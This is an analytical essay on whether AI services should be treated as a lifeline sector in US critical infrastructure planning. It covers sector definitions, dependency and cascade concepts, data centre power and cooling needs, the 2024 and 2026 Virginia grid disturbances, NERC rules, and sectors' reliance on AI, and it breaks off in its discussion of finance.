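# Modelling AI as a lifeline sector in critical infrastructure analysis

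## Critical infrastructure, sectors and lifelines

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems and assets whose loss would debilitate a country's security, economy, or public health or safety. Power grids, telephone networks and water treatment plants are the usual examples. Governments group the operators of these systems into sectors and plan for each sector as a unit. They also single out a few services as lifelines, because losing one directly disrupts many or all of the other sectors. The standard US lifelines are energy, communications, transportation and water.

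Hospitals, banks and public agencies now do part of their work with AI services, meaning AI models and the computers that run them for users. If enough of that work stops when the service stops, AI may be a lifeline, and planners would have to include it when they estimate how a failure in one sector spreads to the rest. An analyst can test this by examining how much other sectors depend on AI. This question is easy to confuse with questions about law or about which agency should be in charge. The terms that distinguish these questions come mostly from US policy.

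### The statutory definition

President Clinton's 1998 directive on infrastructure protection covered only systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". Congress adopted a broader definition in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, which passed shortly after the September 11 attacks and is still law. The Act covers both physical and virtual systems and assets, provided the country needs them so badly that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on its security, its economy, or the health or safety of the public. A trained AI model could in principle qualify as a virtual asset, and the data center that runs it as a physical one.

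The Congressional Research Service, in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), describes this wording as "asset-centric and consequence oriented". An analyst supposes that an asset is lost and asks how bad the result would be, without considering other sectors. A dam above a city could meet the definition even if no business relied on the dam, because its collapse would kill people.

The definition was hard to apply. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began a national database of critical assets with 160 entries in 2003. It then asked the states for nominations, and by 2006 the database had 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had entered its subway stations individually. Congress then ordered a separate, classified list of the most important assets, which held 1,404 by May 2021, with 88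 in the top tier. DHS chose them based on likely deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation and the effect on national security. Those measures suit a dam much better than an AI service, whose outage is unlikely to force a mass evacuation. An AI service would probably have its best chance of qualifying on economic loss.

Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates this work, told government auditors in 2022 that the list was of little use. According to the Congressional Research Service, dissatisfaction with asset lists had by then already moved policy partway towards protecting functions, such as electricity supply, regardless of which assets provide them. CISA's 55 "national critical functions" are an example of this approach. Current practice combines the asset-based and function-based approaches.

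### Sixteen sectors and the agencies that lead them

The Department of Homeland Security's national infrastructure protection plan, *NIPP 2013* (2013), defines a sector as a "logical collection of assets, systems, or networks that provide a common function". The White House's *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2013), a presidential directive usually cited as PPD-21, set out the list of 16 sectors in February 2013. It assigned each sector one lead agency, except for three sectors that received two.

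| Lead agency | Sectors | Lifeline function in the 2013 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; Commercial Facilities; Communications; Critical Manufacturing; Dams; Emergency Services; Information Technology; Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste | Communications |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation Systems | Transportation |
| Homeland Security and General Services Administration | Government Facilities | None |
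| Energy | Energy | Energy |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and Wastewater Systems | Water |
| Treasury | Financial Services | None |
| Defense | Defense Industrial Base | None |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and Public Health | None |
| Agriculture and Health and Human Services | Food and Agriculture | None |

The lead agency is the sector's everyday contact in the federal government. It helps operators find their weak points and takes part in managing incidents. A 2021 defence law changed its official title to "sector risk management agency". Its relationship with operators is mostly voluntary, because private companies own much of the infrastructure.

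Membership of a sector is nonetheless beginning to have legal consequences. Under a 2022 law on incident reporting, covered organisations will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA has estimated that its proposed rules would cover more than 300,000 organisations across the 16 sectors. According to Mondaq's September 2026 article *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, many companies cannot tell whether they are covered, because the sector definitions are inconsistent and the boundaries overlap. This is a particular problem for firms that supply several sectors, such as AI providers.

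The list of sectors has barely changed. A new memorandum replaced PPD-21 in April 2024, but it restated the old definition of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024). There were still 16 sectors in September 2026. CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report*, a review required by the 2021 defence law, identified an opportunity to create sectors for space and for the bioeconomy, but neither is on the list.

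The arrangements for coordinating the sectors have been less stable. In March 2025 DHS abolished the legal framework under which companies and officials had met in confidence since 2006. CISA has since set up a successor, which Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes as four types of council with an initial term of two years. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) commits the government to simpler governance across the sectors and fewer advisory bodies. A proposal for a seventeenth sector would therefore go against the government's aim of reducing this kind of structure.

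### How four services became lifelines

In PPD-21, the White House called energy and communications systems "uniquely critical" because they enable every other sector to function, but it did not list lifelines. It told DHS to consider, in the next national plan, how each sector depended on those two systems and what could replace them during a disruption.

DHS published the plan later that year and widened the group to four "lifeline functions": communications, energy, transportation and water. The plan's wording is looser than later uses of the list might suggest. *NIPP 2013* describes all sectors as relying on the four functions in one passage, but calls them essential to "most" sectors in another. The first passage also includes the words "among others", which leaves room for additional functions.

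Because these functions were labelled lifelines, DHS asked every sector to explain in its own plan how far it relied on them and how it would limit the damage if one failed, including any knock-on failures. Calling AI a lifeline in this sense implies that water utilities, hospitals and railways should each have a plan for losing it.

The list of lifelines left out information technology, although it was already a sector and DHS remarked in the same plan that cloud computing had dramatically changed how operators ran their infrastructure. The list also left out satellite positioning and timing signals, which the plan describes as critical to multiple sectors but which have no sector of their own. Both are closer precedents for AI than the power grid is, because they are shared digital services that many operators rely on and that officials noticed without designating them as lifelines.

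The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) keeps a separate list of "community lifelines" for use after disasters. The Virginia Fusion Center, a state police office that shares information on threats, describes them as the most fundamental services in a community, which let everything else work once responders have stabilised them. Responders use FEMA's list to decide what to restore first, while planners use the 2013 list to trace which sectors depend on which. The planners' sense of "lifeline" is the one that matters for modelling AI.

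Recent federal strategy puts less emphasis on lists of either kind. The 2026 resilience strategy contains no lifelines. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that CISA's October 2026 strategy directs money and staff to infrastructure whose disruption would most harm public safety, the economy and national security. Identifying that infrastructure still requires working out how far the harm from each failure would spread.

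### Dependency and interdependency

A dependency is a one-way need, such as a pumping station's need for electricity. In an interdependency, two systems need each other, though not necessarily equally. For example, the power company needs the telephone network, which in turn needs power.

Most analysts sort these links into the four types set out in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis) explains what passes along each type of link. The AI examples here are illustrations.

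- A *physical* link carries resources or equipment. A data centre that runs an AI service needs electricity from the grid and, in many designs, water for cooling.
- A *cyber* link carries data. A hospital sends recordings of consultations to an AI service and gets written notes back.
- A *geographic* link comes from location. Two rival AI companies have data centres on the same flood plain, next to a telephone exchange, and one flood can stop all three.
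- A *logical* link works through some other mechanism, generally a human decision. A utility puts off closing an old power station because an AI company has announced a data centre nearby. No cable joins the two yet, but the company's plans have already changed what the utility does.

The direction of each link matters as much as its type. In the data centre example, AI depends on energy and water. Such links do not make AI a lifeline, however many there are, because every sector consumes electricity. In the hospital example, a user in another sector depends on the AI service, and the case for AI as a lifeline has to rest on links like that one. Discussions of AI and infrastructure that focus on the power demand of data centres are mostly about AI's dependence on other sectors.

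Logical links are the hardest to study. Petit and Lewis, of Argonne National Laboratory, complain that analysts put them in a catch-all category of "human factors" and seldom include them in assessments. This could be a serious gap for AI, because much of its influence on an organisation comes through people who use a model's output to make decisions. An engineer counting data connections would find the software that calls a model automatically but might miss the manager who consults one every morning.

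### Cascades and common causes

A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in the systems that depend on it. *System and Sector Interdependencies*, a chapter in a Wiley handbook on homeland security, uses the blackout of August 14, 2003, as an example of how hard cascades are to stop. The blackout cut power in Ontario and across large parts of the US Midwest and Northeast.

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw, without one failure causing another. Suppose a bank, an insurer and a hospital have all built products on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that many products share), and the model mishandles a certain kind of date. All three make errors on the same morning, although the AI service never goes down and the bank's errors do not cause the hospital's.

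An AI outage is hard to classify because the classification depends on what the analyst has included in the infrastructure model. If the model includes the AI service as a separate system, the service's failure and the resulting failures of its users form a cascade. If the model omits the service, the same event looks like a bank and a hospital failing at the same time for no visible reason. This is a good practical reason to model AI as a separate system, even if it falls well short of being a lifeline.

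### Three claims about AI

AI is critical infrastructure if the loss of particular AI systems or assets would have a debilitating effect of the kind that Congress described in 2001. One data centre could meet this test even if thousands of others did not. An asset can qualify without the creation of a new sector, and it may already belong to an existing one, such as Information Technology.

The claim that AI is, or should be, its own sector is an administrative one, about whether AI companies have enough in common to plan together and whether one agency should lead them. Under PPD-21, the Secretary of Homeland Security could change the list of sectors only after consulting the White House. Evidence about dependence on AI can inform such a decision but doesn't settle it. A government might create an AI sector because the companies need help with security, or decline to because it already has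 16 sectors and too many councils.

AI is a lifeline sector if a failure of AI services would quickly stop many or all other sectors from working properly. This depends on the other sectors rather than on official designation, so AI could become a lifeline without any official noticing.

A sector can be designated as critical infrastructure without being a lifeline. Commercial Facilities, which includes large retailers, is one of the 16 designated sectors. If every department store closed tomorrow, the economic damage would be severe, but power stations and the telephone network would keep running. Information Technology has also been a designated sector throughout the life of the 2013 plan, but is not one of its lifelines. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* summarises one of the current calls to designate AI, an August 2026 proposal from the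 advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Even if these calls succeed, designation would not settle whether AI is a lifeline.

### Four tests of a lifeline

DHS named its lifelines without setting a threshold for adding new ones. The four tests below are therefore unofficial, drawn up for this analysis from the official definitions. A sector can meet each test to a greater or lesser degree. Only breadth is essential to a lifeline, since both the directive and the plan rely on it. The other three properties determine how much damage a failure does and how long it lasts.

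*Breadth* is the number of sectors that need the service. The plan's weaker wording, "most" sectors, would mean at least nine of the 16. Communications sets a higher standard, because FEMA's *Critical Infrastructure Sector Descriptions* describes it as underlying the operations of all businesses, public safety organisations and government. A sector can also use a service without needing it. If a water utility's staff write their emails with a chatbot, the utility uses AI, but it needs AI only if its output of clean water falls when the chatbot is down.

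*Speed* is how soon the dependent sectors fail. In the 2013 plan, DHS asked for studies of dependencies "over different time frames", and the conclusions can depend on the time frame chosen. An electric pump with no backup stops as soon as the power fails, whereas a factory without deliveries can run on stock for a while. AI services probably span this range. An outage in a tool that drafts reports leaves a backlog, while an outage in one that sorted emergency calls would matter within minutes.

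*Substitutability* is what can replace the service, for how long and at what cost. Even electricity has substitutes, which is why PPD-21 told planners to look for them. A hospital with a diesel generator, for example, can run without the grid until the fuel runs out. The possible substitutes for an AI service are another company's model, a model on the user's own computers, older software, or people doing the work by hand. Each has to keep working through whatever stopped the original. A second provider that rents space in the same data centre won't help if a fire shuts the building down, and staff can take over only if enough of them still know how to do the work.

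*Feedback* is whether the other lifelines also depend on the service. Energy and communications depend on each other, so a failure in one can disrupt the other and make the original failure worse. For example, a blackout can disable the networks that repair crews use, which prolongs the blackout. AI needs electricity. If grid operators also need AI to keep the grid running, an outage in either can prolong an outage in the other. If they do not, a power failure will still stop AI services and disrupt everyone who relies on them, but an AI failure will not interrupt the power supply.

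## What an AI sector would contain and what it needs to run

Before applying any of these tests, an analyst has to decide which companies and machines count as AI, and that choice can determine the result. If the power plant beside a data centre counts as part of AI, the analyst will find that AI needs less from the energy sector. Counting every spam filter that uses machine learning would put AI in all 16 sectors, but then no single failure could stop all of it.

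### Who supplies each layer

An AI service depends on several industries. The table starts with the hardware and names the best-known suppliers in each layer.

| Layer | What it provides | Main suppliers in 2026 | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors and memory for AI computation | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture) | Very high |
| Data centres | Buildings, power and cooling | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and specialist landlords | Moderate by owner, high by location |
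| Cloud platforms | Rented computers and the software that manages them | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | High |
| Foundation models | General-purpose models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and developers such as Alibaba and Mistral that let users download models | High for the strongest models |
| Products | Tools for particular jobs, such as taking medical notes | Thousands of software companies | Low |

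In the chip layer, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD have competing designs, but all four rely largely on TSMC, in Taiwan, to make them. TSMC relies on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. At the other end of the table, many products use the same few foundation models, so the failure of one model could disable many products at once.

Some companies also work in nearly every layer. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents out computers, trains models and sells products. If a hospital uses Google's model and a bank rents Google's computers to run another company's model, one fault at Google could stop both models from running. An analyst who counted suppliers layer by layer would miss this shared dependence.

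### ARI's definition

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that wants the US government to designate AI, published a definition of the sector in August 2026. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* includes the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. It divides them into four components:

- *Model development and software* ("brains") covers the design, training and evaluation of models, and the trained models themselves.
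- *Compute infrastructure* ("brawn") covers data centres and the hardware in them that runs AI.
- *Hardware design and manufacturing* ("building blocks") covers chip designers, chip factories and their supply chain.
- *Operational and delivery systems* ("benefit delivery") covers the platforms that serve models to users at scale.

Most products that use AI fall outside this definition. A bank that builds its own fraud detector on a foundation model still counts as a bank, because its primary purpose is banking. The primary purpose is harder to determine for a cloud data centre that runs shops' websites and payroll systems alongside AI.

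ARI treats energy, communications, water and several other industries as separate sectors, but includes their infrastructure in the AI sector if it is built specifically for AI computation or becomes "an inherent part" of that computation during operations. Its examples are the communications links between AI data centres, and the transmission lines and on-site generation that supply them.

The purpose-built test is workable because an inspector can establish that a gas turbine on a data centre campus supplies only that campus, and assign it to AI. The "inherent part" test is much looser, because any substation that supplies a running data centre is part of its operation, even if it also supplies a town. Applied literally, this test would put a large part of northern Virginia's grid in the AI sector.

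Moving the turbine into the AI sector also changes the dependencies, because the campus now needs gas instead of electricity from the energy sector. Unless the analyst adds the gas link, the campus will look self-sufficient.

Failures in ARI's components also affect users on very different timescales. A fault at a company that hosts models stops its users within seconds, whereas a fire at a chip factory might take months to affect anyone who already has a working service. This is harmless if the sector exists so that companies can plan together, but it is a problem for calculating failures, because a single figure for the output of "AI" would have to cover both timescales.

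### Three possible boundaries

The narrowest useful boundary is compute only, which means the chips, servers and data centres. These are physical, so an analyst can measure them in megawatts (MW). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, is close to adopting a boundary like this. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) summarises NERC's draft rules on "computational load" for PJM, the company that runs the grid in Virginia and other eastern states. The rules cover sites that mainly house computing equipment, whether for AI, cryptocurrency mining or other data centre work. Owners would have to register sites of at least 50 MW with a grid connection of at least 100 kilovolts. An analyst of AI would need to separate AI from other computing, which NERC does not need to do because the electrical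 effects can be the same.

Defining the AI sector as hosted services limits it to those that providers run for users over a network. This definition covers failures that a count of hardware would miss, such as a faulty model update on working machines. It excludes chip factories and the models that organisations run for themselves.

The broadest definition of the sector includes all AI wherever it runs, such as a hospital's own scan-reading software and the software inside a security camera. This definition is useful for finding flaws that many systems share. It is less useful for studying outages, because most of these systems don't share a switch, cable or building whose failure would stop them all.

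All three boundaries overlap with existing sectors. According to CISA, the Information Technology sector provides hardware, software and IT services, and it provides the internet jointly with the Communications sector.

| Boundary | Already in Information Technology | Already in Communications |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | Servers, chips and cloud data centres | Network equipment in and between data centres |
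| Hosted AI services | Cloud platforms and model software | The links that carry requests and answers, if the analyst counts delivery as part of the service |
| All AI | All of the above, plus AI features in ordinary software | All of the above, plus the models that telephone companies use to manage their networks |

The widest boundary also overlaps with every sector that runs its own models. The hospital's model for reading scans, for example, already belongs to the Healthcare and Public Health sector.

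If an AI sector overlaps with an existing sector, the model counts some output twice. Suppose a cloud data centre produces 100 units of output a day, 40 of them AI services. If an analyst leaves all 100 in Information Technology and also adds the 40 to a new AI sector, a fire that destroys the building will appear in the model as a daily loss of 140 units instead of 100. Moving the 40 units from Information Technology to the AI sector corrects the total, but the two sectors still share a building. The analyst also has to add a geographic link between them, or the model will treat their failures as independent.

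Hosted services are the most suitable boundary for testing whether AI is a lifeline. Their failure has a definite start and end, and it directly affects users in other sectors. Analysts can then model data centres, networks and chip suppliers separately, as things the services depend on.

### Hosted and local models

When an employee of a water utility sends a question to a hosted model, the utility's software passes it over the internet to the provider. The provider's computers check the account and find a free machine, chips in a distant data centre compute the answer, and the network carries it back. If any of these steps fails, the employee gets no answer.

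The utility may be able to avoid most of these steps by running the model itself. A trained model is a set of files, mainly the numbers, called weights, that determine its output. The utility can store a copy on its own disks and run it on its own chips. The copy needs power and cooling in the utility's building, but it still works if the developer goes offline or out of business.

Some arrangements are less independent than they look. A program on the utility's own machine may contact the developer to check a licence, or send difficult questions to a hosted model. A utility that downloads a model but runs it on rented cloud computers can keep using it during an outage at the developer, but not during one at the cloud company. Several leading developers don't release the weights of their best models, so utilities can't run local copies of those. If a model has a flaw, every local copy has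 it too.

An analyst therefore has to ask where an organisation's model runs. Two utilities could give the same answers to a survey about AI use even though only one of them runs its model on a provider's servers and would stop work during an outage there.

### Electricity, networks, water and chips

Electricity has the best figures of any input. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* cites a Harvard-led estimate that 403 hyperscale (very large) data centres in the US used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year. That is an average of about 23 MW each. Some new AI sites are far bigger. In 2025 the developer Crusoe announced a planned capacity of 1,200 MW for its campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses.

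Clusters of data centres draw even more. In slides presented with Wharton's, the Virginia utility Dominion Energy gives a maximum load of 4,248 MW for its Loudoun County cluster and 2,186 MW for the one in Prince William County. Two smaller clusters, in Mecklenburg County and east of Richmond, reach 519 and 384 MW. These figures cover data centres of every kind, so they are upper limits for AI.

When grid power fails, a data centre's batteries take over at once. They are meant to last only through a brief disturbance or until a backup generator starts, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites use a spinning flywheel instead of batteries. The generators run until their fuel is gone. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours' fuel on site, and deliveries can extend that if the roads are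 open. ARI warns that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power.

The need for backup power also depends on whether the chips are being used for training or inference. Training can resume later from a saved copy of the model, though some time is lost. During inference, users are waiting for answers, so a company short of fuel would probably stop training first.

If a storm or a construction crew cuts a data centre's only external fibre link, its users lose the service immediately, even if it has plenty of diesel for its generators. The backup is a second route, which can serve indefinitely if it is separate from the first. ARI notes that fibre, power lines and roads often share a corridor, so a single accident can cut several at once. Network equipment also needs electricity. After Hurricane Katrina, the US Federal Communications Commission tried to require 24 hours of backup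 power at telephone exchanges and eight hours at mobile phone masts, but the rule never took effect.

Cooling is necessary because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. If the pumps or fans stop, the chips can overheat within minutes, so a site's generators have to power the cooling equipment as well as the computers. Some sites cool by evaporating water and need a constant supply. If the mains fail, they can run only until their storage tanks are empty, which typically takes hours. Others recirculate the same liquid and can go much longer without a delivery. An analyst would have to ask each operator which design it uses and how much water it stores.

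A halt in chip deliveries does not affect a running service at first, because installed chips can work for years and a provider can replace occasional failures from its spares. Chip supply therefore hardly matters in an outage lasting a few days. A halt does slow growth, and it delays recovery if a fire destroys a data centre.

A service stops when the first of its inputs runs out. Suppose a site has three days of diesel and 12 hours of stored water, but the network hub that connects it to users has four hours of battery power. In a regional blackout, users lose the service after four hours.

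### The Virginia disturbances

Data centres can also cause trouble for the grid that supplies them. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. PJM places the event in Dominion's territory. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then reconnected it several times, which is standard practice because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This one did not clear, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, counting the original fault. Each short circuit lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the voltage nearby fell to 25% to 40% of normal.

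The grid's protective equipment worked correctly, but about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared. NERC found that all of it came from data centres, whose own equipment had switched them to backup power. Many of the data centres had a control that switched the site to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, by which time the short circuits had lasted 166 milliseconds in total. About 1,260 MW then left the grid for hours.

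When demand drops suddenly, generators keep producing power that nobody is using. Frequency and voltage rise, and if they rise too far they can damage equipment or cause further disconnections. In 2024 both stayed within safe limits. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and settled in about four minutes. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it.

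POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that each data centre had behaved as its designers intended. Switching to batteries costs the owner almost nothing, while a computer crash is expensive, so owners set their equipment to switch early. Companies then copied these designs from campus to campus. The result was a common-cause failure for the grid, though users of the data centres may not have experienced a failure, since the computers can keep running through such a switch.

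A larger disturbance followed on July 22, 2026, when a conductor came loose on another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. A first group of data centres, drawing 2,970 MW, switched to backup power. PJM reports that this raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to switch too. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of these preliminary figures. That was nearly 4% of demand on PJM's whole system and more than a fifth of demand in Dominion's zone. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

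The second group's disconnection was a cascade, produced by a feedback loop in which a grid disturbance causes data centres to disconnect, the loss of their load disturbs the grid further, and more data centres disconnect. This loop involves only the electrical behaviour of the buildings. It would work the same way if every chip in Loudoun County were mining cryptocurrency, and NERC has seen similar disconnections at cryptocurrency mines. The loop is evidence that AI's data centres can disturb the grid, but not that the grid needs AI's output, which is what the feedback test for a lifeline requires.

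### What NERC has required since

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and sent grid companies recommendations in September 2025. The companies' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for handling data centres. The disconnections continued, and according to the *POWER Magazine* commentary, NERC counted two of more than 1,000 MW in 2025.

In May 2026 NERC moved to its highest level of alert, which it had used only twice before in 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to demand dropping or swinging within seconds, which left operators little or no time to respond.

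NERC's alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies. The companies should collect better technical data on data centres, study how much demand a fault could remove, and reassess a site if its owner expands it or changes its use. They should also test new sites before full operation, work with owners to keep sites connected through routine faults, install fault recorders, and set up direct communication with site operators. Companies had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalise them for failing to act on the alert.

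In its alert, NERC asks grid planners to find out whether each site does ordinary computing, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, possibly with a percentage for each. An analyst could use those percentages to divide a mixed data centre between the AI and Information Technology sectors.

On July 16, 2026, six days before the 3,800 MW disturbance, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, ordered NERC to submit the first binding rules for computational loads by the end of the year. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) says that NERC's voluntary timetable did not give enough certainty.

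In August, NERC (2026) released drafts for comment that include three new standards. One covers the connection, study and modelling of data centres, another operating data and communications, and the third protective equipment and the recording of disturbances. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

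These first standards do not include a minimum "ride-through" requirement, which would specify how deep and how long a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. Of the possible measures, this would most directly prevent another Virginia event. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027. Texas has had a ride-through rule since August 1, 2026, and PJM asked FERC in November to approve one for its region.

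### Restarting after a blackout

Grid operators plan for the possibility that they will have to restart a dead grid, and they do it in stages:

1. They start a few power stations that need no outside electricity, such as hydroelectric plants.
2. They send power from these along selected lines to start larger stations.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand in balance, and join the restored areas together.
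4. They reconnect the largest customers once there is enough generation to supply them.

A big data centre would normally get power back late in this process, because its demand could overwhelm a small, newly restored grid. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC also warns that large loads can cause new problems if their reconnection is uncontrolled. Current policy treats data centres more as customers to disconnect in a shortage than as customers to protect. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes proposals from six regional grid operators that would affect how often large customers face supply cuts.

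This order would fail if operators relied on a hosted AI service at the third stage, for example to choose which blocks to reconnect, and the service's backup power ran out before the grid could supply its data centre again. If the data centre had enough fuel for the first 24 hours of the blackout, but the normal sequence took 30 hours to reach it, the service would stop at hour 24 and the operators couldn't continue the restoration needed to bring it back.

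The operators could try to avoid this by supplying the data centre earlier, but they might need only a few of the machines in a building that draws 100 MW, and there may not be that much power to spare early in a restart. They would also have to restore power to the network hubs between the data centre and the control room, and perhaps to the pumps that supply its cooling water. Hospitals and water utilities would be waiting for the same electricity.

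Better solutions have to be prepared in advance. The operator could run the model on its own machines in the control centre, which has backup power. It could use a service in a region with a separate grid, provided the communications links survive. Or it could make sure its staff can still do the job without AI. NERC already requires restoration plans and annual training for the operators who carry them out, so a company could test itself by running an exercise with its AI tools switched off.

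There is little evidence that any operator has reached this point. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is "becoming essential to managing our energy grid" and that each depends on the other. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in. But the preface, where they make these claims, doesn't name an operator that needs AI today. ARI cites a 2024 Department of Energy report which found that the industry had long used machine learning to analyse data from sensors, meters and power plants. This shows that the industry uses AI, but not that the grid would stop without it.

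The July 2026 disturbance is weak evidence against such a need. PJM and Dominion attribute the recovery to control-room staff, who reduced generation and adjusted voltage, and to automatic protective equipment. Neither company mentions AI, although a short presentation might well omit software the staff were using. The operators' restoration plans would be much better evidence, since a plan that relied on AI would have to include a way to power it.

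## How far other sectors depend on AI

A water utility whose staff write emails with a chatbot uses AI but doesn't depend on it. A call centre that has dismissed most of its staff and answers the phone with a chatbot does depend on it, because it couldn't replace the chatbot in time to keep up with calls. A whole sector's dependence can be measured as the share of normal output it would lose at a stated time after the AI stops.

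### What adoption surveys leave out

Most published figures measure how many people or companies use AI, rather than how much they depend on it. ARI cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees used AI at least several times a week. It also cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily. In a PYMNTS report, the share of chief operating officers whose companies had AI-powered cybersecurity systems rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024.

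These percentages don't measure what people use AI for or how easily they could manage without it. The 64% of federal employees, for example, might be using it to polish emails or to decide benefit claims. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as adoption. In an MIT study that ARI cites, 80% of companies had explored general tools such as ChatGPT and 40% had deployed them, but only 5% had put a system built for business use into production. That 5% probably includes most of the companies that have rebuilt a process around AI and would struggle to undo it.

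Surveys can miss dependence too. A bank clerk who never uses a chatbot may still rely on a fraud model that checks every payment. A better survey would ask what happened to the organisation's output the last time its AI was unavailable, and who did the work instead. Hardly anyone has collected this information from infrastructure operators. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, which describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, reports "limited visibility" of where operators use AI and how dependent they are becoming.

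### Older machine learning and foundation models

Much of the AI in infrastructure is older than ChatGPT. Banks have used machine learning to detect fraud for more than a decade, according to a Treasury report that ARI cites, and security teams were scanning logs with early AI in the 1990s. A typical model of this kind does one job, such as scoring a card payment or a set of sensor readings. It often runs on the operator's own computers, and engineers have had years to work out what to do when it fails.

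Most organisations reach foundation models over a network, so an outage at OpenAI or Anthropic stops the tools that call that company's models. It doesn't affect a fraud model running in a bank's own data centre. A sector said to "run on AI" may depend on older models like this one and not on hosted services, which could all fail together in an outage.

### Seven sectors

Operators seldom publish their fallback plans, so the last column of this table contains estimates inferred from the fallbacks. "Basic service" means the lights stay on, calls connect, payments clear and patients get treatment.

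| Sector | Does AI advise or act? | Fallback | Basic service without AI (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Mostly advises | Simpler forecasts, larger reserves, operators' judgement | Weeks or longer, at higher cost |
| Communications | Acts on some network settings; advises call-centre staff | Fixed settings; ordinary search tools | Weeks or longer, with slower customer service |
| Finance | Acts in fraud checks; mostly advises elsewhere | Fixed rules and manual review | Days or longer, with more fraud or more refused cards |
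| Health | Mostly advises | Clinicians write notes and sort scans themselves | Weeks or longer, though some urgent cases wait longer from the first hour |
| Transport | Acts in driverless cars; mostly advises elsewhere | Human drivers, fixed signal timings | Driverless taxis stop at once; other transport continues |
| Water | Mostly advises | Fixed control rules and routine inspections | Weeks or longer, with more faults missed |
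| Government | Mostly advises | Staff, spreadsheets, another model | Weeks for most offices; slower intelligence work from the first day |

In energy, companies use AI to forecast demand, find equipment that is about to fail and search documents. *MIT Technology Review* reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator would pilot a generative AI tool to read reports of planned equipment outages, which engineers had been searching by hand. The older forecasting models matter more because operators use them to schedule power stations. An operator that lost these models could use a cruder forecast and keep more plants in reserve to cover the larger error. This would cost money but shouldn't cut off anyone's power. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes, only in general terms, utilities using AI to balance load, where a failure might leave less time to react.

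Telephone companies use software to adjust radio settings and switch off idle equipment at night. If the software stops, a mast can generally keep working with fixed settings, though it will waste some power. The companies use foundation models mostly in customer service. Verizon told Reuters in 2025 that an assistant built on Google's Gemini models was helping its call-centre staff answer questions. Those staff could still take calls without it, as long as Verizon keeps enough of them.

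Finance has the clearest case of AI acting without human review. A fraud model approves or blocks a card payment in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to check. If it fails, the bank can apply fixed rules, such as refusing large foreign purchases, but these will catch less fraud and annoy more customers. Banks do depend on these fraud models, but they are the older kind of model. Banks mostly use foundation models to write code, answer customers and summarise documents.

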